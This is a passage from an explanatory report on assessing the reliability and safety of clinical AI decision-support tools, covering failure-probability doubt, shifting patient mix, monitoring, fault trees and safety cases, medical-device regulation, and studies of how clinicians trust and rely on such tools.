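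They distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. For a clinical tool, the theory might include the assumption that cases are independent, and the model would include the chosen operational profile and disturbances. The mismatch between the variances and upper bounds in Dong and colleagues' paper is a problem with the calculations, or at least with how people report them.

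One of their examples is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The analysis used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion. A flawed analysis therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the system is dangerous, and q matters as much as d.

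Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can, in general, lower a probability as easily as raise it, but when p is one in a million, almost any plausible q is higher. When p is larger, the adjustment hardly matters. For example, hospital A's pmi was 4.9%. If there is a 1% chance that the tool actually fails as often there as it does at hospital B, 11.1%, the overall figure rises only to about 5.0%.

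### How sure an expert has to be

An evaluator who cannot defend any value of q can assume, as in conservative Bayesian inference, that the tool always fails if the analysis is wrong. The formula then becomes p + d − pd. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, apply it to a practice they had seen in real safety cases, where engineers who need a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 build a strong argument for 1 in 10,000 and treat the extra factor of ten as a margin for doubt. Under the worst-case assumption, that margin is enough only if the engineers are at least 99.91% confident in the stronger claim.

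An upper limit on q makes the requirement much easier to meet. If the engineers could show that their figure of 1 in 10,000 was wrong by at most a factor of 100, q would be at most 1%, and about 91% confidence would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of limit but consider it harder to defend than the worst case.

Doubt also raises the average in less extreme cases, because a failure probability cannot fall below zero but can easily be ten times higher than expected. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an expert who thinks the most likely failure probability is 0.003. If the expert's beliefs are spread widely enough around that value, the average is 0.01.

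Something similar happened when 12 experts judged a safety system. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure probability. The group was about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 1%, yet the average of its beliefs was about 1%. A hospital told that experts are 90% confident the failure probability is below 1% should not assume that the expected probability is well below 1%.

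### When the doubts are guesses

One objection to the formula is that it replaces a careful estimate with two guesses, because nobody knows d or q. The table shows how much the result depends on them when p is one in a million.

| Chance that the analysis is wrong (d) | q = 0.1% | q = 5% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
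| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |

These figures are too far apart for anyone to quote one as the tool's reliability, so the objection is right on that point. But every figure is at least twice the original estimate. To keep the overall figure below two in a million when q is 5%, an evaluator would have to believe that the chance of a serious mistake was at most about 1 in 50,000. Few people could say that about a new analysis of a clinical model.

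There is also some evidence about d. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They consider this a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts, which imply dose errors in about 1–2% of administrations, even though the staff had strong reasons to get the dose right.

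*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay about public risk assessment, gives a practical reply to the same objection. It discusses the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*, who had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The essay argues that rough expert judgements are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. A hospital is in this position, because its doctors will go on admitting and discharging patients whether or not it installs the tool.

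Guesses about how doubtful each assumption is can still mislead if the evaluator combines them mechanically. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that some methods treat every claim in an argument as necessary and independent, so each additional claim lowers the total confidence. Suppose an evaluator has a 2% doubt about each of the seven assumptions behind Dong and colleagues' model. Multiplying the seven confidences of 98% gives about 87%, or a total doubt of about 13%. An evaluator who listed only three of the assumptions would report a doubt of about 6% for the same analysis.

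A better use of the formula is to find which doubt contributes most and look for evidence about it. Wang and colleagues' search for the least favourable disturbance distribution reduces the doubt about the disturbance model, but not about the labels or the patients. A separate line of argument can reduce several doubts at once. If a simulation and a test on new patients each have a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01%. If both use the same faulty records of patient outcomes, that chance could be close to 1%.

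### A changing mix of patients

A correct analysis can become wrong when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a tool fails on 5% of patients in a vulnerable group and 0.1% of all other patients. If the vulnerable group makes up 5% of patients, the pmi is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. If the group's share rises to 30%, the pmi becomes 1.57%. A hospital with 5,000 patients a year would then see about 79 failures instead of 17, even though the tool's failure rate in each group is unchanged.

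The hospital can calculate the new pmi by reweighting, which means keeping each group's failure probability and updating its share. This requires no new outcomes, but the result can be much less certain if the original test included few patients from a group whose share has grown. Suppose the test included 100 patients from the vulnerable group, and the tool failed on five of them. The exact 95% interval for that group's failure probability is 1.6% to 11.3%. The group therefore adds 0.08 to 0.56 percentage points to the pmi when its share is 5%, and 0.5 to 3.4 points when its share is 30%.

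Reweighting works only while the failure probability within each group stays the same. Other changes require more work.

| What changes | Example | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of known groups | More patients on chemotherapy | Reweight |
| Measurement errors | A new blood analyser | Rerun the tool on old records with a new disturbance model |
| The tool | A retrained version | Run it on labelled records that the developer did not use for training |
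| Kinds of patient | Children in a tool tested on adults | Collect new patients and outcomes |
| The link between records and outcomes | A vaccine or a new treatment | Collect new outcomes |

More than one of these changes affected CORONET. A hospital could reweight the original results to account for the larger share of patients sent home within a day in the Omicron wave, but it would need new outcome data to find that deaths had fallen to zero while the scores barely changed. Reweighting would also not have revealed the tool's lower specificity in new countries.

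The groups can also hide the reason for a failure. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) cites a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patients' characteristics and hospital procedures, almost regardless of what the X-ray showed. Such a system could get worse when a hospital reorganized its X-ray department, even if the patients and their injuries stayed the same. An evaluator who had grouped patients by age and severity would see no change in the mix of patients, and so no reason to test again.

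### Noticing a change before the outcomes arrive

Some changes show up in the inputs on the day they happen. Suppose a hospital assesses 40 patients a day, and on average two of them belong to the vulnerable group. It could set an alarm for any day with eight or more patients from that group. If the group's share stayed at 5%, the alarm would go off falsely about once every four years. If the share jumped to 30%, the alarm would have a 94% chance of going off on the first day.

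Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the operational profile from the stream of incoming records and adding a method that detects sudden changes. The detection method is necessary because running averages react slowly. Ten days after the share jumps from 5% to 30%, its 90-day running average would be only 7.8%.

The same change takes longer to detect by counting failures. At 40 patients a day, failures would rise from about four a month to about 19. If it takes a month to learn whether each recommendation was right, the hospital would have the first full month's figures two months after the change. By then, the tool would have failed about 38 times.

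The hospital also has to leave out patients whose outcomes are still unknown. If it divided the 19 failures it knew about after two months by all 2,400 patients seen in that time, it would get 0.8%, half the true rate. The right denominator is the 1,200 patients from the first month.

A hospital cannot detect a change in how the same records relate to outcomes by monitoring inputs alone. It can also track how often doctors override the tool, or have a clinician review a random sample of cases each week. Both methods warn the hospital sooner than waiting for outcomes would, but they measure agreement with doctors, who may not yet have noticed the change either.

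Outcomes can be misleading too, because the tool affects them. If it warns that a patient is in danger and prompt treatment prevents the illness from getting worse, the warning looks like a false alarm. Patients sent home on the tool's advice may go to another hospital when they become ill, so the first hospital counts them as successes. Monitoring therefore has to include some follow-up of discharged patients.

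### One cause, many patients

A miscalibrated blood analyser affects every patient it tests, so a tool that relies on its results does not fail independently from one patient to the next. Suppose the tool normally fails on 0.5% of patients, but fails on 20% on the one day in 100 when the analyser is miscalibrated. Its average failure probability is about 0.7%. For a hospital with 40 patients a day, the table compares this tool with one that has the same average but fails independently.

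| | Independent failures | Miscalibrated analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure probability | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| How often five or more patients are affected in one day | About once in 300 years | About three times a year |

The average does not reveal these bad days, and a test can easily miss them. Testing 1,000 patients at this hospital takes 25 days, and there is a 78% chance that none of those days is bad. In that case, the evaluator would report a failure probability of about 0.5%, with an interval that does not account for the analyser. Testing the same number of patients over more days would help, as would testing the tool separately on records with a simulated calibration error.

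Using several hospitals reduces the problem only if the hospitals do not share its cause. Their analysers may drift at different times, but a software update can reach every hospital at once. If an update started sending CRP results in milligrams per decilitre instead of per litre, for example, every value would be ten times too low, and severely ill patients would look much healthier. Ord and colleagues mention a spacecraft that NASA lost on its way to Mars in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

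Suppose the mistake makes the tool fail on 10% of patients at 100 hospitals and takes two days to correct, causing 800 failures. Averaged over five years of use, these would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the failure probability. A hospital can catch this kind of error without waiting for outcomes by running a fixed set of test records through the whole system after each update and checking that the recommendations haven't changed. Installing updates at a few hospitals first limits the number of patients affected.

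A mistake in the evaluator's own analysis is also a shared cause. The earlier figure of 1 in 2,000 means an average of 2.5 failures a year among 5,000 patients, but the hospital would almost never see two or three. This is because there is a 99% chance that the analysis is right and the hospital sees practically no failures, and a 1% chance that it is wrong and the hospital sees about 250.

This makes the first weeks of use especially informative. If the tool fails on 5% of patients, it has only a 1% chance of getting the first 90 right. So 90 correct recommendations in a row, confirmed by outcomes, would reduce the chance that the analysis is wrong from 1% to about 0.01%, and the overall failure probability from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 170,000. The calculation assumes that q, the failure probability if the analysis is wrong, is 5%. If q were only 0.1%, the hospital would learn almost nothing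 from those 90 patients.

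## From a failure probability to a safety case and a regulator's decision

A wrong recommendation harms a patient only if a doctor acts on it and the patient then gets worse. A hospital therefore needs more than a tool's failure probability to decide whether the tool is safe. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument covers the whole system, including its users, because a model cannot cause physical harm on its own, as Dong and colleagues point out.

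### Listing the hazards

Safety engineers first look for hazards, situations that could lead to harm if nobody controls them. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) works through the example of a model that recommends doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model learned from hospital records which sequences of doses tended to lead to survival.

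Jia mapped every step from entering the patient's data to giving the drug, then considered what would happen if someone left out a step, did it too early or too late, or got the wrong value. One resulting hazard was a sudden change in dose. A sharp drop could cause a stroke, kidney failure or a heart attack, and a sharp rise could cause an irregular heartbeat or fluid in the lungs.

The analysis lists 19 possible causes of this hazard. They include a kinked tube, a nurse's arithmetic error, another patient's test results and a value entered in the wrong units. In another, the model recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. Only five of the 19 causes concern how developers designed and trained the model.

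### From a tolerable harm to a limit on the tool

A fault tree shows which combinations of failures lead to a hazard. With an OR gate, any one of several failures is enough, and with an AND gate, all of them have to happen. Engineers can work up the tree to calculate the probability of the hazard from the failure probabilities of the parts, or down it to turn a tolerable probability of the hazard into a limit on each part's failure probability. Dong and colleagues demonstrate this on an underwater vehicle, but the same steps apply to an admission tool. The numbers in the following example are invented.

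Suppose a hospital will tolerate one death or lasting injury per 10,000 severely ill patients from wrongly sending patients home. If one in ten patients wrongly sent home dies or suffers lasting injury, the hospital can tolerate ten such discharges per 10,000 severely ill patients. A mistaken discharge can happen in three ways, joined by an OR gate.

| How a severely ill patient goes home | Probability | Per 10,000 severely ill patients |
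|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends admission, and the doctor overrules it | 4 in 10,000 | 4 |
| The tool is out of order, and the doctor misses the illness | 1 in 1,000 × 10% | 1 |
| The tool recommends discharge, and the doctor accepts | Depends on the tool and the doctor | 5 at most |

The first two take up five of the ten discharges, which leaves five for the tool's own mistakes. If doctors catch 90% of those mistakes, the tool can miss up to 50 severe cases in 10,000, or 5 in 1,000.

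This limit applies to severely ill patients, so the hospital cannot compare it directly with the pmi. If 20% of all patients are severely ill, 5 misses per 1,000 severe cases equal 1 miss per 1,000 patients overall. The pmi also includes needless admissions, which contribute to a different hazard, such as a shortage of beds. Dong and colleagues say that an evaluator should count only the misclassifications that affect safety.

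The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, recommends the same backward calculation. The manufacturer looks up the highest acceptable probability for a given severity of harm, then traces the chain of causes back to the software.

### When the tool reassures the doctor

Suppose the tool misses 2 in 1,000 severe cases, and doctors working without it miss 10%. Multiplying the two error rates gives 0.002 × 0.1, or 2 missed patients in 10,000, well below the limit of 5.

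But a doctor who sees a patient the tool has missed also sees a recommendation to send that patient home. If this reassurance lowers the share that doctors catch to 60%, the result is 0.002 × 0.4, or 8 in 10,000. The tool is no worse than before, but the system now exceeds its limit. The correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(doctor misses, given that the tool has missed)

The next table shows how much the requirement for the tool depends on the doctors. The last column uses the rule of three.

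| Share of the tool's misses that doctors catch | Wrong discharges per 10,000, if the tool misses 2 in 1,000 | Highest miss rate that meets the limit of 5 in 10,000 | Severe cases needed in a test without a miss (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 5 in 1,000 | 600 |
| 60% | 8 | 1.25 in 1,000 | 2,400 |
| 0% | 20 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 6,000 |

A cautious evaluator without evidence about the doctors would use the bottom row, which gives them no credit at all.

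A doctor and a tool might miss the same patient for reasons other than reassurance. They often rely on the same blood results, so a mislabelled sample misleads both. Some patients also have unusual symptoms that are hard for both to interpret. Suppose half of the tool's misses have such a shared cause, and doctors catch 20% of those and 90% of the others. They then catch only 55% of the tool's misses, even if they ignore its advice.

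The hospital therefore has to measure how often doctors catch the cases that the tool misses, which is hard because there are so few. Among 10,000 severely ill patients, the tool would miss about 20. If doctors caught 12 of those, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share they catch would run from 36% to 81%. The rate of wrong discharges could then be from about 4 to 13 per 10,000 severely ill patients.

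An experiment can collect more evidence by showing doctors bad advice on purpose. For example, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios, including some in which an AI system's suggested doses differed from what clinicians had given. However, doctors who know they are in an experiment may check the advice more carefully than they would on a busy shift.

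### How much risk is acceptable

The limit of one death or lasting injury in 10,000 was an assumption, and a real hospital would have to justify the limit it chose. Dong and colleagues describe several principles that regulators use, and these can lead to different decisions about the same tool. In the example, doctors who catch 60% of the tool's misses wrongly send home 4 + 1 + 8 = 13 severely ill patients in 10,000.

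One principle is to compare the tool with current care. Doctors working alone miss 10% of severe cases, or 1,000 in 10,000, so 13 in 10,000 is a large improvement even though it exceeds the limit of ten. A much less accurate tool could also pass this test. CORONET would have sent home 28 (5.2%) of the 536 patients who needed oxygen or died. If doctors caught 60% of such misses, the remaining misses would send home about 209 in 10,000 severe cases, about a fifth as many as without a tool.

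Dong and colleagues think average human performance is a promising benchmark for many machine learning systems. They mention that Picardi and colleagues (2019) used doctors' performance this way to argue for the safety of medical diagnosis systems. The comparison requires good data on current care, which may not exist. It can also hide a change in who gets hurt, since the 13 patients may include some whom an unaided doctor would have admitted.

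Another principle is equivalence to something already in use. In the United States, manufacturers can bring many new medical devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already sold there. French railway law similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. If an older admission tool leads to ten wrong discharges in 10,000, a new one that leads to 13 fails this test, although both are far better than no tool. Repeated comparisons can also raise the accepted risk. If each new device may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten replacements could be 2.6 times the original.

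British regulation often requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that a developer must keep reducing it until further reductions would take disproportionate cost or effort. Suppose a lower threshold for admission would cut the tool's misses from 20 to 10 in 10,000 severe cases, but would fill 500 more beds unnecessarily. Doctors already catch 60% of the misses, so the change would prevent only four wrong discharges. A hospital could reasonably refuse it because it would cause 125 needless admissions for each wrong discharge prevented.

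The hospital would find it harder to refuse a cheaper measure, such as hiding the recommendation until the doctor has recorded an independent judgement. If doctors then caught 90% of misses again, the total would fall from 13 to 7. A comparison with current care gives the hospital no reason to look for such a measure once the tool has passed, so the comparison works better as a minimum requirement than as the only test.

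### The argument that the evidence is enough

Dong and colleagues provide a template for the written safety case, which consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. The main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is vague, so the template replaces it with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. The developer must also argue that these requirements are clear, cover every source of danger and are strict enough.

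The template then divides the requirements among the parts of the system, a step that depends on a further claim that the fault tree is adequate. For a classifier, the template ends in a claim such as "we are 95% confident that the pmi is below the required limit". The evidence for this claim comes from the paper's reliability assessment model, and each of the model's four steps has its own argument. The model's assumptions appear as separate claims that the developer must justify.

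For the admission tool, an argument of this kind might include the following claims.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital has identified the important hazards | An analysis by doctors, nurses and engineers | Nobody considered that a laboratory might change its units |
| The fault tree combines the failures correctly | A study of doctors who receive wrong advice | The analyst used the share of cases that doctors catch without the tool |
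| The tool misses at most 1.25 in 1,000 severe cases | A test on patients with known outcomes | Nobody followed up the patients who went home |
| The test patients resemble future patients | A comparison of their records | A new treatment changes which patients become severely ill |

The main benefit of such a structure is that a critic can see which assumption to attack. For example, the developer must give a written defence of the rule that lets the classifier label empty cells. But the structure does not make a weak assumption stronger.

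Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case leaves several claims undeveloped, some because they require expert judgement in each case. They also warn that analysts who lack experience or data may do the hazard analysis or the fault tree badly. For a clinical tool, the biggest gap would be the evidence about how doctors use it.

### Two safety studies of sepsis treatment

Jia built a safety case around the sepsis model and changed the model when the analysis revealed a problem. One requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose be "close to clinician practice". To test this, Jia counted how many of 2,160 patients had at least one change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses.

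| Who chose the doses | Patients with a sudden change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

Jia got from 35% to 8% by giving the model information about the previous dose and penalizing large jumps in dose during training. The change reduced the model's estimated score for patient outcomes from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the clinicians. Jia used the safety analysis to improve the model as well as to assess it.

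Jia concludes that the modified model meets the requirement, but its rate is still almost three times the clinicians'. Chance does not explain the gap, since the 95% intervals are about 2.1% to 3.5% for the clinicians and 6.7% to 9.0% for the model. Whether 8% is "close" to 3% is a matter of opinion because the requirement contains no number, which a fault tree could have supplied. The study also used the same 2,160 patients to find the problem and to check the correction, so the 8% may be somewhat optimistic.

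The safety case also includes the claim that the barriers between a bad recommendation and the patient are diverse and effective. These barriers include the pump's alarm, nurses who can question a dose, and the doctor's final decision. To help doctors judge the advice, Jia ranks the measurements that most influence the model. Most of these measurements make clinical sense, but the ranking does not show how many dangerous recommendations a doctor would catch.

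In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) studied the AI Clinician, a system that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. They used expert opinion and published research to define four kinds of unsafe decision, then counted them in hospital records.

| Decision labelled unsafe | Occasions when it was possible | How often clinicians made it |
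|---|---|---|
| No vasopressors and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| The highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | about 54% |
| The highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Across all 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty for unsafe decisions, and the number fell to 18,929, or 1.9%, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

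The labels must be right for this to support a claim that the system is safer than current care. When more than half of clinicians' decisions in a situation count as unsafe, the definition of "unsafe" may be too broad. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 paper on accountability and safety, notes that a single blood pressure target for sepsis increasingly looks inappropriate.

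The retrained system also had an advantage, because its training penalized the same four decisions that the researchers then counted, and the overall counts come from the training data. The result shows that developers can teach such a system to avoid some specified mistakes, but it provides no evidence about dangers that nobody specified. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

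### What the standards and laws require

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If they cannot estimate the probability of harm, the standard lets them evaluate the risk using a list of possible consequences. A tool's failure probability is only one of the numbers needed to estimate the probability of harm to a patient.

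IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, is more cautious about failure probabilities. According to the Johner Institute, the 2006 edition stated that experts did not agree on how to calculate the probability of software failure with traditional statistics. If a software failure could lead to a hazard, the manufacturer had to assume that the probability of failure was 100%. Taken literally, this rule would make many standalone programs unacceptable, because every dangerous error would be treated as certain to occur.

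IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) narrowed the rule. Manufacturers must still assume that the software fails when they determine its safety class, but they can use realistic probabilities when they estimate risk. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, explains that software belongs in Class A if no injury is possible, Class B if only minor injury is possible, and Class C if death or serious injury is possible. The class determines how much work the manufacturer must do to meet the standard.

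The assumption is sensible for this purpose because, without it, a manufacturer could claim that its software almost never fails and use that claim to avoid the work needed to support it. The amendment does allow measures outside the software to lower its class. For an admission tool, the obvious measure is a doctor's review, so the evidence about reassured doctors matters here too.

The 2015 text is still current. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee was preparing another draft of the second edition, after the previous one drew almost 1,500 comments. It thought the edition might be published in 2029.

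The Johner Institute suggests that, when estimating risk, manufacturers can assume a failure probability of at most 1% per use for new software if they develop it properly and their tests run nearly all of the code. This is poor guidance for machine learning. A neural network usually runs the same lines of code for every patient, so a test on one patient could run nearly all of the code. Its errors come from the numbers it learned in training, and only tests on many patients can show how common those errors are.

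Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing disturbances. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it requires developers to state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. It does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum failure probability. The high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that developers report performance with confidence intervals and separately for subgroups of patients. Festor and colleagues note that the FDA has also proposed a framework covering a product's whole life, including its use after approval.

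None of these texts requires a developer to report a failure probability under random disturbances. A developer can still use one as evidence, for example to support an estimate under ISO 14971 or a claim of resilience under Article 15. A regulator who receives such a figure would have to ask which disturbances it covers and whether it counts wrong outputs or only changed ones, because the rules do not specify either.

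The National Academies' 2025 report concludes that machine learning components make significant numbers of errors, and that engineers have to design the rest of the system to account for these errors. It calls for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions in which people will use them. Hospital A's low overall pmi would not be enough to meet that standard, because the tool often fails on one small group of patients.

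The report also warns that some assumptions are impossible to check before a system is in use. For example, a developer might add a detector that alerts the doctor when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. To estimate how often the detector fails, the developer must assume that the unusual patients in the test resemble those who will arrive later.

The National Academies describe the accuracy target for a component as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the errors that remain and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere. In the admission example, helping doctors catch 90% of the tool's misses instead of 60% would cut wrong discharges from 8 to 2 in 10,000. To get the same result by improving only the tool, the developer would have to reduce its misses from 2 to 0.5 in 1,000. To support that claim, the developer would need to test the tool on about 6,000 severely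 ill patients and find no misses.

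## Whether reliability figures earn clinicians' trust

The share of a tool's mistakes that doctors catch depends partly on how much they trust the tool. A tool is trustworthy for a given use if it performs well enough to deserve reliance. Trust is a user's attitude toward the tool, while reliance is acting on its output, such as changing a decision to match its recommendation. A doctor may trust a bad tool, ignore a good one, or call a tool unreliable and follow it anyway.

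A hospital should aim for clinicians to rely on a system as much as its performance justifies, which sometimes means trusting it less. In *Authors' Reply*, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that this applies to their own decision support system, which gives empathetic explanations of its advice. Such explanations may help clinicians accept good advice but could also make it harder for them to reject bad advice. Showing a reliability figure on the screen might have the same effect.

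*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance when a person at first disagreed with the AI system. It counts how often people switched when the system was right and they were wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the system was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both measures, while someone who always follows the system would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

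### What clinicians ask for

Kelly argues that evidence of reliability finally persuades health systems to adopt a tool. Clinicians first engage with a tool because its outputs make sense to them, a response Kelly calls intrinsic trust. Decisions to deploy it depend on extrinsic trust, which rests on evidence that the tool performs reliably on different patients in real conditions. Without such evidence, clinicians may distrust a good tool or trust a bad one. Kelly did not test this argument on people.

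Interviews with eight obstetricians and five midwives in England are consistent with the argument. In *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) asked them about OxSys, a tool then in development to estimate risk during labour from recordings of contractions and the baby's heartbeat. The participants cared little whether a company or a university had built it, "as long as it works and it’s reliable", as one midwife put it.

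Dlugatch and colleagues conclude that these clinicians wanted reliability rather than trustworthiness. The clinicians only wanted to trust that the output was correct. Dlugatch and colleagues use "trustworthiness" in a narrower sense than the one above, for something a person trusts in and expects to have good intentions.

The clinicians also wanted to judge the evidence themselves. One obstetrician asked for the sensitivity, the specificity, the number of recordings tested and the margins of error. A midwife wanted to know when the tool does not work. Several asked for a risk score that took the whole patient into account. But none of the 13 had used OxSys, and Dlugatch and colleagues leave open how well people without training in AI can assess such evidence.

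In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) asked 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at one American health system whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient. Their trust depended on how ill the patient was.

| Patient | Clinicians who would trust the AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 43 of 57 (75%) | 63% to 85% |
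| Deteriorating, on a ward | 27 of 57 (47%) | 35% to 60% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 25 of 57 (44%) | 32% to 57% |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 25 of 57 (44%) | 32% to 57% |

The scenarios were hypothetical, and the respondents were volunteers. The respondents may have expected the AI to make more mistakes on sicker patients, or thought that the same mistake would do those patients more harm. Either would be a good reason for caution, and a single pmi for all patients would address neither. An admission tool is meant for patients like those in the last row, for whom fewer than half of the respondents would trust it.

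### What clinicians do when the tool is wrong

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied how clinicians used CORONET, the admission tool for cancer patients with COVID-19. In an online questionnaire, 23 doctors, nurses and other clinicians decided whether to admit each of ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw CORONET's recommendation and score. For the other five, they also saw how the patient compared with earlier patients and which measurements had contributed most to the score.

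CORONET wrongly recommended discharge for two of the ten patients. One, Daniel, had kidney trouble and a dangerous reaction to chemotherapy he had received three days earlier. The other, Christine, had also had chemotherapy recently. Both needed to be admitted for reasons unrelated to COVID-19, the only condition CORONET assesses.

| | Clinicians who made the right decision |
|---|---|
| Eight patients for whom CORONET was right | about 88% on average |
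| Daniel (recommendation and score only) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Christine (with the explanation) | 12 of 23 (52%) |

Together, the clinicians caught 43% of the wrong discharges, well below the 60% assumed for reassured doctors in the safety case example. The explanation may have helped with Christine, but she was also a different patient from Daniel, and everyone saw her after him. Explanations made no significant difference to the trust clinicians reported.

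No group made the same decisions without CORONET, so some of the 23 might have sent Daniel home anyway. Wysocki and colleagues argue that the ten cases were about equally difficult, and therefore attribute such decisions to CORONET's incorrect recommendations. Nine participants also finished the questionnaire in under 15 minutes, which is too fast for decisions about ten real patients.

Wysocki and colleagues gave the participants no measure of CORONET's performance, so the study did not test whether a reliability figure changes trust. When asked what they wanted from such a tool, 22 of the 23 clinicians considered it important to know how uncertain a recommendation was.

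Dermatologists made the opposite mistake in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where it was right and they were wrong, and they kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and it was wrong. Across these 1,953 disagreements, their first answers were right 569 times and their final answers 626 times. Following the AI every time would have given 1,384 right answers.

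Greater trust would have helped the dermatologists and harmed Daniel. A hospital that tries to increase trust without first measuring reliance cannot know whether it is helping or doing harm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports of both too little and too much reliance.

Clinicians can also become more confident without making better decisions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians became significantly more confident when they used the tool, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. The paper presents clinicians' ability to separate their confidence from the model's accuracy as an advantage, but it seems more like a safety concern.

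### Whether doctors learn from the outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether experience corrects misplaced trust among physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because recovery rates were the same in both groups.

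| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment / without | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the treatment, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

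The physicians' choices made the labels hard to check. In the first experiment they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover without treatment. More troubling, in the second experiment they rated a useless treatment as moderately effective, even though they left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated and these recovered as often as the rest. Their ratings of almost 70 suggest that many physicians simply reported how often treated patients recovered.

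In the first experiment, physicians also rated the AI's reliability after seeing all the patients, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Those who rated it higher did not follow the labels significantly more than the others, although Vinas and colleagues had expected them to. A hospital that surveys its doctors about a tool may therefore learn little about how they use it.

Vinas and colleagues caution that the task was artificial. The physicians had no medical knowledge of the disease and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Deferring to it may therefore have been reasonable at first, but it is harder to defend after 60 outcomes.

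### Showing people how accurate the tool is

The most direct way to test whether people trust a reliability figure is to show it to them and measure what they do. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which nearly 2,000 people recruited online used a model to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. People's final answers agreed with the model about 75% of the time when the researchers said it was 60% accurate, and about 82% of the time when they said it was 95% accurate.

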